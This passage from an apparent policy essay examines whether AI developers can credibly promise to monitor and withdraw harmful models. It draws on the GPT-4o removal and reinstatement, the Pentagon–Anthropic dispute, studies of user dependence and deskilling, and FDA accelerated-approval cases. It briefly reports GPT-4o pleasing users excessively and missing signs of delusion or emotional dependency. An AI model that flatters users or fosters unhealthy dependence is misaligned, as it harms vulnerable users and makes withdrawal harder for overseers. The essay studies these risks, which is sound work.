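Businesses that depend on a model want assurance that it will stay available. Michael feared that Claude might stop working while an operator was using it on a mission, which Defense One quoted him as calling "a risk I cannot take". He was worried that Anthropic's limits on use made the model unpredictable, but a promise to monitor and withdraw a model creates the same problem for customers, because the developer must be able to stop the model at short notice, even while someone is relying on it.

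A developer's contracts with customers can conflict directly with its promise to withdraw a defective model. Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will be available 99.9 per cent of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, and withdrawing the model for just one day would reduce availability to 96.7 per cent. If the developer finds a serious defect, it must break one of the two promises, and usually only the customer with the contract can claim money when its promise is broken.

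A notice period creates a similar conflict. Twelve weeks' notice makes sense when a developer retires an old model that works properly, because customers can test a replacement. But if the model is harmful, the harm continues for those 12 weeks. Suppose that notice in the worked example reduces users' losses from 1,000 to 50. This saves 950 but adds 1,200 in harm, so the required q rises from 0.71 to about 0.76. Notice would be worthwhile in this example only if it achieved the same saving in less than nine and a half weeks.

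O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts expressly allow the developer to restrict a model in an emergency and require backup plans. The contract could keep the long notice period for ordinary retirements and exempt emergencies from the availability guarantee. The exemption would have to be narrow, or a developer could excuse any technical failure as a safety measure. Tying it to a published trigger and requiring a written explanation within a few days would make such abuse harder.

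The parties must also decide who pays for customers' losses when a model is withdrawn. In the previous section's example, a developer owed customers $50 million if it withdrew its model. Without that obligation, the developer would be better off withdrawing once the chance of exposure reached about 33 per cent, rather than 39 per cent, but customers would bear the whole loss. Insurance could protect customers while discouraging withdrawal less than the obligation does. If the developer buys insurance before release, it will already have paid the premium when the defect appears, though it might still hesitate to withdraw for fear of higher premiums later.

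### Preparing customers for withdrawal

The best protection for a business is a fallback, another system that can take over when the model is withdrawn. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael in March as saying "I need redundancy", and in September he told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute with Anthropic. To keep a fallback working, a business has to maintain prompts and tests for both models, which costs money whenever either one changes. It should also check that the second model doesn't run on the same cloud or share the first one's defect. For some work the fallback can be older software or a person.

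Even a good fallback can encourage people to use AI where they shouldn't. O'Brien and colleagues say it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start in some cases, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Partial restrictions reduce the number of customers who need a fallback. If a defect appears only when the model browses the web, the developer can switch off browsing and leave the insurance company's claims system running. To do this, the developer must build the model's features so that each can be disabled separately, and tell customers which ones it might disable. In an example by O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds someone using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model available only to approved customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

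Exemptions like this can prevent serious harm. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity for the US government, lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute with Anthropic. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was warning at the time that AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

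But exemptions suit some defects much better than others. A hospital can reasonably keep a model when the danger is that criminals misuse it, but should be the first to lose a model that recommends the wrong doses. Attackers could also break into exempted accounts and keep misusing the model, which is why a company in another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues decides against exempting its approved customers.

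The Pentagon's rules for exemptions from its ban on Claude are a useful example. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer could let a unit keep Claude past the deadline only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and that the unit had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. CBS News reports that nobody else could grant an exemption. The weakness of this rule is that customers who never prepare an alternative are the most likely to qualify. An AI developer could avoid this by agreeing on exemptions before an emergency, giving each one an end date, and requiring the customer to have a working fallback by that date.

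Drills would show whether these plans work. The developer could announce an hour in which it will switch off a model for customers who have agreed to take part, then measure how long it takes to stop every copy and how many customers' products keep working. Later drills could come without warning. Drills would also reveal uses of the model that customers had forgotten. The Pentagon had to ask its commands about such uses after the dispute had begun. A drill also has to redirect enough requests. Sending 1 per cent of them to a fallback model can show that a product works with that model, but not that the fallback has the capacity for the other 99 per cent.

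## Users who depend on the model

Individual users can resist a withdrawal as strongly as businesses do. OpenAI rolled back a five-day-old update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without much trouble. When it removed the whole model that August, users persuaded OpenAI to reverse the decision within about a day.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. There was no transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the new model.

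TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that users filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with complaints and that some cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it in future.

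On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But only people paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. That 0.1 per cent could also still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

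This time OpenAI didn't give way, though the campaign was still going eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article, describes an October proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive. OpenAI could never withdraw the model again once it had released the weights.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August as a product change, not in response to harm, so the episode is an imperfect guide to whether a developer would keep a promise to monitor and withdraw a model. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o without breaking any commitment, and it would probably have resisted the users' protest for longer if it had found a serious defect. But it restored the model even though it had written the week before that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". To Vima's article also reports that officials said in internal meetings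 that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they struggled to contain its potential for harm. If so, the users' protest may have caused a six-month delay in a step that would have protected some of them.

### What the #keep4o posts can show

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post, settled on ten categories and applied them to the whole set with high agreement. About 13 per cent of posts described reliance on GPT-4o for work, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Six per cent described both. Most posts (59 per cent) fitted none of the ten categories.

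Lai also found that the way OpenAI removed the model mattered. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The share was 52 per cent among posts with the strongest language about being forced to change, but there were only 31 such posts.

The posts came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to use the hashtag, and people who post in public may exaggerate their grief. The percentages therefore describe a protest and don't measure what share of all users depended on GPT-4o. Wu's later collection of 61,846 posts covers eight months and several languages but has the same limitation because it uses the same hashtag.

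The influence of the users who depend on a model may matter more to a monitoring promise than their number. OpenAI attributed its reversal to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users". These paying customers cared a great deal about keeping the model, while nobody campaigned for the people who might have benefited from its removal.

### Four kinds of dependence

Users can depend on a model in different ways, and a replacement helps with some much more than others.

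| Kind of dependence | What the user loses | Would another model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment | A familiar companion | Often not, because the attachment is to this model |
| Work habits | Time spent changing routines and prompts | Usually, after some adjustment |
| Lost skill | The ability to do a task unaided | Yes, if it is good enough at the task |
| Reliance for health or safety | Help that prevents illness or injury | Only if it is safe and available at once |

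If a developer withdraws one model while good alternatives remain, the users who suffer most may be those attached to that model. Users' loss of the skill to do the work themselves matters more when the alternatives share the model's defect or when a government restricts all of them.

### Work without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, four months after its launch, and lifted the ban later that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new software version fell by about half in Italy in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no significant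 change.

The researchers no longer conclude that output fell by half. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces their earlier paper, covers more than 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison. It reports no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days, although Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed on their projects. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code.

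Users also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, the share of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale. Use of a hard-to-block form of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. These workarounds were possible because OpenAI still offered ChatGPT elsewhere. A developer closes that route if it stops the model everywhere, but not if it removes the model only from its own app. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, software developers could still use it, and some users were already building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

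The Italian evidence suggests that removing a new and fairly unreliable tool does little lasting damage to work. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing current models, which are far better at programming and which people have had years to build into their routines.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days. They postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long things would take. One junior developer said he could not "even catch a bug". Some also understood their work better and felt it was more their own. The sample is tiny, and participants could easily put things off because they knew that access would return. After a permanent withdrawal, users would still have to do the tasks they had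 postponed.

### Whether people lose skills

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. A drop of that size means doctors find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000, which would leave patients worse off after a withdrawal than if the hospital had never used AI.

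The cause of the fall is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so differences in patients or season may explain some of it. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload as another possible cause. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system was introduced, and busier doctors may miss more.

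A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after giving it up. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last phase, and this rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The trial was too small to settle the question, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

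How people use AI seems to affect how well they work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a set of experiments in which people who had asked an AI for direct answers solved fewer problems and skipped more once they lost access, even compared with their own earlier scores. Those who had used it in other ways did about as well as before or better. People chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates, who most often asked AI to explain concepts. Access improved their learning, and a smaller gain remained when they no longer had the tool.

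### Why the promise weakens with time

In the worked example on early release, a developer that finds the defect should withdraw the model unless users would lose more than 5,100 units. Suppose their loss would be 50 at launch and rises by 50 a week as they come to rely on the model. In week two the loss is 150, so the developer should clearly withdraw the model, and its promise to do so is credible. By week 102 the loss is 5,150, and even a developer that cared only about the public would leave the defective model in use. The promise is then no longer credible, even if the developer made it sincerely.

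The loss from withdrawing a model grows relative to the harm from its defect when each user comes to depend on it more deeply, for instance by forgetting how to do a task or building a daily routine around it. Adding users doesn't change this balance by itself, because it raises both the loss and the harm, but it does make protest against a withdrawal louder.

Some evidence suggests that length of use matters. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts longer, while the time they spent with AI each day made no difference. Because the effect was a reduction in loneliness, it doesn't show that long-term users lose more, and early adopters may also differ from other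 people. None of these studies compared similar people who lost the same model after different lengths of use, and the weekly increase of 50 is only an illustration.

Slow harms are the hardest to address by monitoring a model and withdrawing it. If a model gradually makes people emotionally dependent on it, the evidence may take a year to appear, and by then the users who most need to stop using it will be the least willing. A promise to monitor is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the harm is dependence.

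### Does dependence show that the model is good for people?

People often depend on things because they are useful, so a developer shouldn't treat every objection to withdrawal as a sign of unhealthy dependence. A programmer may rely on a model because it helps them get more done. The worked example counts these lost benefits as part of the loss to users.

But users can lose more when a model is withdrawn than they gained from using it. If a model adds 10 units of value a week and users forget how to do work that was worth 5, they lose 15 a week when it is withdrawn. Their protest then reflects a real loss, but anyone who judges the model's benefit by that protest will overestimate it.

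People may also misjudge what a model does for them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations and led people to meet others more often, with no significant change in the time they worked. The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks later among those who answered a follow-up survey. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some turned to friends and colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. But the effect on loneliness was small, and people may have got less done in the same working time. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent.

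VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a stronger argument, that people resisted GPT-4o's retirement because it was so good at pleasing them, and that their resistance was therefore evidence of a defect. That may be true of some users, but a developer could dismiss any complaint this way. The developer needs separate evidence of harm, such as what happened to users over time.

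Removing a model abruptly can also harm users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a user whose Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. An average improvement among 625 volunteers doesn't rule out harm to someone who loses their main source of support during a crisis. A flattering model may also harm such users most, so the developer can't protect them just by leaving it running.

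### Limiting dependence from the start

A developer can label an early release as a trial and state when it ends. The label alone does little to keep users from depending on the model. Kreitmeir and Raschky noted in 2023 that programmers already relied on ChatGPT at work, although people still considered it a test version. A fixed end date, after which access stops unless the developer has finished the missing tests, is harder to ignore.

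Capping the number of users limits the total damage, but each user can still become just as dependent. The developer can limit that dependence by capping how long each person has access. If people use the model for eight weeks and then return to the older one, they keep up their old habits and skills. Short trials miss slow harms, so the developer could also run a longer trial with a small group of informed volunteers. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without AI to keep doctors in practice and check whether their results are getting worse.

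Advance notice helps users when a model's retirement isn't urgent. In March 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' warning in its *Model Release Notes* before removing GPT-5 Thinking mini from the menu, twice as much as it gave for GPT-4o. Business and education customers can keep some older models for a limited transition, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Users need to know when they sign up that an urgent withdrawal may come without warning.

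The developer can still help users after an urgent withdrawal by letting them export their conversations and instructions, offering a replacement with an adjustable tone, and directing those who used the model for emotional support to a person. What users do in place of using the model also matters. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of autistic children who had a social robot at home, 18 families put the robot away. Eleven reported more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, and nine reported more screen time.

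OpenAI made a mistake in August 2025 by removing the familiar models on the day it released the new one. If a developer keeps the older, better-tested model available throughout a trial, users can return to it, and the developer can roll back to it if the new model proves harmful.

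## Drugs approved on the promise of later trials

AI developers have been promising to monitor their models for only a few years, too short a time to know how many of those promises they will keep. Drug makers in the United States have been making a similar bargain since 1992. Under the accelerated approval programme, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug early if the company agrees to finish testing later. The FDA had granted 278 of these approvals by the end of 2021, making the programme the largest record of early release in exchange for later evidence.

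### How accelerated approval works

The programme grew out of the HIV/AIDS crisis and covers drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, describe its steps:

1. The company tests the drug against a surrogate measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood. A surrogate responds sooner than what patients care about, such as living longer or feeling better.
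2. The FDA approves the drug if the surrogate makes a real benefit reasonably likely. The label has to state that nobody has yet established that benefit.
3. The company carries out a confirmatory trial, a study to show that the drug works, by a deadline agreed with the FDA.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails, or the company doesn't complete it, the FDA may withdraw the drug.

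The FDA approves a drug separately for each use, so it can withdraw approval for one use and leave the others in place. A failed trial allows the FDA to withdraw approval, whereas a trigger would require it to. A company that objects can ask for a hearing, and its drug can stay on sale until the FDA decides.

### How often companies finished the trials

Omae and colleagues studied the 57 non-cancer uses that the FDA approved in this way between June 1992 and May 2018, and followed them until January 2022. The FDA had required 86 confirmatory trials, of which 17 were still unfulfilled. The median time from approval to a completed trial was 39 months.

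Nine trials, covering eight uses, failed to confirm a benefit. The FDA withdrew approval for only one of those uses because of the failure, an antibiotic for a resistant infection, 136 months after approving it. But four of the others gained regular approval, mostly after another trial had succeeded. The other three had been neither confirmed nor withdrawn.

Missed deadlines were common among newer drugs. In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) examined accelerated approvals for cancer and other diseases from January 2012 to July 2021. Companies typically had 3.5 years to finish a trial. By September 2021, 100 trials had either finished or reached their deadline, and 54 of them were late. These included 39 of the 84 trials of cancer drugs and 15 of the 16 trials of other drugs. Because 14 of those 16 trials concerned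 blood diseases, they are weak evidence about other conditions. Half of the late trials had since met their requirements, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete and typically 1.8 years overdue.

Deshmukh and colleagues point out that companies face few consequences for delay and can keep selling the drug in the meantime. In *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022) found that the main US public health insurance programmes had spent $67.9 billion by the end of 2020 on drugs that first received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. About a quarter of that was spent on drugs while they were still unconfirmed: $11.1 billion on drugs the FDA later converted to regular approval, and $5.8 billion on drugs it had not converted by the end of 2020. These figures include some spending on other uses of the same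 drugs, which the data don't separate.

A company still has good reason to finish its trial if it expects the drug to succeed. Median public spending on a drug was $35 million a year before its approval was converted to full approval and $199 million a year afterwards, though sales of a new drug often grow even without conversion. If the company expects the trial to fail, it has more to gain by delaying it.

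The timing of cancer trials fits this explanation. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later gained regular approval. Those whose confirmatory trials showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years to gain it, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Large benefits are also quicker to detect, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone stalled. Either way, a late trial is a warning sign, and an AI developer that keeps postponing the tests it promised deserves the same suspicion.

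### Which approvals ended in withdrawal

Evidence available at approval gave some indication of which cancer drugs would fail. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 cancer uses approved from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were undecided. Uses whose early trials showed only a low benefit, on a scale developed by European cancer specialists, had about 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 14), but it suggests that the FDA could have asked for more evidence on the weakest drugs before approving them. A developer should similarly be slower to rely on a monitoring promise when a model's existing test results are poor.

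Most of these withdrawals were voluntary, usually after discussions with the FDA or a critical review by its outside advisers. Only two required a formal hearing or an appeal. The FDA can therefore often get a use withdrawn without a long dispute, but a company that contests the withdrawal can delay it by years.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), by the FDA official who ran the drug's withdrawal hearing, women who took Makena in an early trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than those who didn't. The trial wasn't designed to show whether their babies were healthier. The FDA approved the drug on 3 February 2011 and required a larger trial to find out.

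The later trial of Makena enrolled about 1,700 women and finished in late 2018. The drug did not reduce early births or improve the babies' health. It could also cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, according to Perrone (2023), in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*.

The FDA's drug centre took until 5 October 2020 to propose withdrawal. The drug's maker asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA agreed to one in August 2021 and held it in October 2022, after a year of preparation that included disputes over documents.

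Covis Pharma, which by then owned Makena, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. But it argued that the women in the trial mostly lived outside the United States and had been at lower risk than those in the first trial. It wanted to keep selling the drug for women at higher risk while it ran another study. Its evidence included a new analysis of 87 women from the failed trial. Searching subgroups after a trial has failed often produces a promising result by chance, and the FDA's analyses found no group that clearly benefited.

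The FDA's advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit from Makena. They voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole didn't show that it worked, and 14–1 against leaving it on the market during another study. Makena was the only approved treatment for its purpose, but one adviser said that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work".

Covis also claimed that a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on sale. The patients' representative on the committee suggested the opposite, saying that if the drug were available, she would find a way to get it rather than be assigned at random to receive it or not. But another member feared that withdrawing the drug would discourage women from joining a trial. The disagreement matters for AI because early release can make some of the missing tests harder to do. Once nearly everyone uses a model, researchers may struggle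 to find a comparison group that doesn't.

Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reported that Covis eventually offered to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended its approval of the drug and the generic versions on 6 April 2023. According to Perrone, this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, although it had withdrawn individual uses of drugs before.

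Makena was on sale for more than 12 years, including over four years after the failed trial had finished. Covis's appeal accounts for much of those four years, but the FDA itself took nearly two years to propose withdrawing the drug.

### Elevidys and the three-day refusal

Informal pressure can work much faster. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2023 for patients who could still walk, according to NeurologyLive (2025). It later granted regular approval for those patients and accelerated approval, conditional on a confirmatory trial, for those who couldn't walk.

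Two teenage boys died after receiving Elevidys, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying it for patients who couldn't walk. A third person, aged 51, died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy in a trial. All three deaths were linked to liver injury. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) reports that on 20 June Sarepta told the FDA about the third death. But when the company announced layoffs and a stronger safety warning in July, it didn't mention the death, and financial analysts sharply criticized the omission.

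On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) told families that the company would keep supplying patients who could walk. The company said it had found no new safety problem in that group. This was reasonable to raise, but Sarepta was judging the safety of its own most important product.

The FDA had other leverage over Sarepta. On the same day, it halted the company's trials of gene therapies for another form of muscular dystrophy and revoked a special status it had given the technology behind them. Sarepta gave in on Monday evening, and its chief executive cited the need for a "positive working relationship" with the agency (Beaney, 2025, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*).

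By 29 July, the pause had ended for some patients but remained for those who couldn't walk (Pharmacy Times, 2025). A year later, Sarepta was still selling Elevidys, but sales were falling and the company had lost most of its market value in two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

The FDA got the drug withdrawn in three days without using its formal power, whereas withdrawing Makena took 30 months. WBUR explains that the formal process can take months or years, so the agency usually asks companies to withdraw a drug, and they almost always comply. They have good reason to, because they will need the FDA's permission for their next trial, label or drug. An AI developer has less reason to comply with a request from an official whose permission it doesn't need.

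Sarepta got another early approval despite its record with earlier drugs. WBUR notes that the FDA had approved three other Duchenne drugs from the company since 2016 and none had been confirmed to work. Critics had long complained about the company's unfinished studies. A company that can break one promise and still get the same terms for its next product has little reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises.

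Stopping shipments also did nothing for patients who had already received Elevidys, since nobody can take back a one-time gene therapy.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also clarifies how the FDA withdraws a drug after a failed trial, which should shorten disputes. It didn't apply to the Makena case because it excluded withdrawals that had already begun.

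Past approvals give some support to starting trials sooner. In Tibau, Hwang and colleagues' study, cancer drug uses with a trial under way at approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Among uses that were eventually withdrawn, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues found a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years for those with a trial under way at approval and 7.3 years for the others. But companies may start trials sooner for drugs they are confident about, so requiring every company to start early might shorten the wait by less than these gaps suggest.

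It is too early to tell how well the reform works. Trials are usually due 3.5 years after approval, so one for a drug approved in early 2023 would have been due in mid-2026, and many trials finish late. The revised withdrawal procedure doesn't seem to have made formal action quick enough to replace informal requests, since WBUR still called the process cumbersome in July 2025.

An AI developer could adopt the main idea immediately. If it wants to release a model before a 12-week test is finished, it can at least start the test before the release. This ensures that someone has paid for the test and that the developer can't spend months after release designing it.

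### The case for the bargain

Companies did keep many of their promises. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, argue that the programme has largely succeeded and that critics rely on a few bad cases. They work for Amgen, a drug maker with an interest in the programme, but their basic counts come from FDA records. The studies with the widest coverage give these results:

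| Approvals studied | Followed until | Total | Regular approval | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancer, 1992 to May 2018 (Omae and colleagues) | January 2022 | 57 | 43 | 4 | 10 |
| Cancer, 1992 to 2022 (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues) | August 2024 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| All drugs, 1992 to 2021 (Beakes-Read and colleagues) | December 2021 | 278 | 139 | 32 | 107 |

The last row overlaps with the other two, so the rows can't be added. Of the 107 undecided approvals in that row, 77 were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion, so counting them as broken promises would be unfair.

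By a rough calculation, early approval of cancer drugs may still have been worthwhile. The 102 uses later converted to regular approval reached patients a median of 3.1 years sooner, or about 316 years of earlier access in total. The 31 withdrawn uses were on sale for a median of 3.8 years, or about 119 years in total. If each use had the same number of patients, early approval did more good than harm as long as a year of access to a drug that was later withdrawn harmed patients less than about 2.7 times as much as a year of access to a successful drug helped them.

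This probably makes the programme look better than it is. Without early approval, companies would have had a stronger reason to finish their trials quickly, so patients might have waited less than 3.1 years. Regular approval also doesn't guarantee that a drug helps people much. Trials had shown that patients lived longer for only 34 of the 102 cancer uses converted to regular approval. Skydel and colleagues found that for 23 of their 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure, so a company could satisfy the requirement without showing the benefit the programme was supposed to confirm.

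Beakes-Read and colleagues also argue that withdrawals have become much faster. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 10.4 years for drugs approved from 1992 to 2001 and 3.5 years for those approved from 2012 to 2021. The later figure is lower partly because it leaves out the slowest withdrawals, which had not happened yet. A drug approved in 2015, for example, could not have taken ten years to withdraw by 2021. The paper also counts 22 of the 30 undecided approvals older than 3.2 years as on schedule, but 12 of those were on schedule only because the FDA had accepted new dates.

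### How far the comparison applies to AI

The largest difference between drugs and AI models is that a company can't legally sell a drug without the FDA's approval, and has to stop selling it if the FDA withdraws that approval. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model and when to withdraw it. Time inconsistency is therefore a greater danger for their promises, because the company that would lose money from a withdrawal also decides whether to make it.

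Drug trials also have a defined endpoint, the outcome used to judge success or failure. The Makena trial compared women who received the drug with women who received a placebo, on the share of births before 35 weeks and on a combined measure of death and illness among newborns. The dispute still lasted for years, even though both sides agreed that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit. Without a precise trigger, a promise to act on "serious harm" from an AI model leaves far more to argue about, including whether the model caused the harm.

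Drugs change slowly, if at all. Makena was the same drug in 2023 as in 2011, so the results of a trial that took years were still relevant. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for only about 15 months. A 39-month trial of an AI model would usually end long after the developer had replaced the model, and the developer could then say that the results no longer applied.

AI developers also have less excuse for leaving promised tests unfinished. They don't have to recruit patients or wait for babies to be born, and many of their tests take weeks. A developer that wants to keep its promise should therefore find it easier to finish testing a model than a drug company does to finish a trial. Developers can also switch off a hosted model centrally, whereas the FDA acknowledged that some Makena was already with suppliers and patients when the agency withdrew approval.

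The 136-month withdrawal is a poor guide to how long a dangerous AI model would stay available. Most of these drugs had failed to show a benefit, which is less urgent than clear evidence of harm. Omae and colleagues found no withdrawals for safety reasons among their 57 non-cancer uses, although the FDA added or changed its most serious warnings for 27 of them. The comparison is closer when a model's harm is slow or disputed, because the developer can always ask for more evidence.

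Accelerated approval also requires a reason for speed. Patients with a serious disease and no good treatment may reasonably accept the uncertainty of a new drug, and their doctors can tell them what is still unknown. However, people can usually wait another 12 weeks for a new AI model because they can keep using the old one, and those harmed by the new model may never have agreed to the risk.

The drug programme's most useful lesson for AI is about missed deadlines. Companies with overdue trials could keep selling their drugs, so delay cost them little, and the FDA had to build a case for removal. If an AI model were instead given a trial release with a fixed end date, its developer would lose money by being late, and nobody would have to make a case for withdrawing it.

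## Recalls of cars, aircraft and medical devices

Car makers in the United States can sell a new model without a regulator's permission, so they resemble AI developers more closely than drug companies do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before companies build them, but it can order a recall. Aircraft and many medical devices do need approval, but faults still appear once people use them.

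### How a car recall works

NHTSA opens an investigation when complaints, company reports or news stories suggest a fault. For example, it opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Waymo because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation, may move to a deeper engineering analysis, and can then press for a recall. Makers usually declare the defect themselves, without an order from NHTSA.

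According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the maker must then file a report describing the fault and a free remedy, and write to owners within 60 days, even if the remedy isn't ready. It must also report how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and annually for three more. These steps don't stop people from driving the car, so most car recalls are repairs rather than withdrawals.

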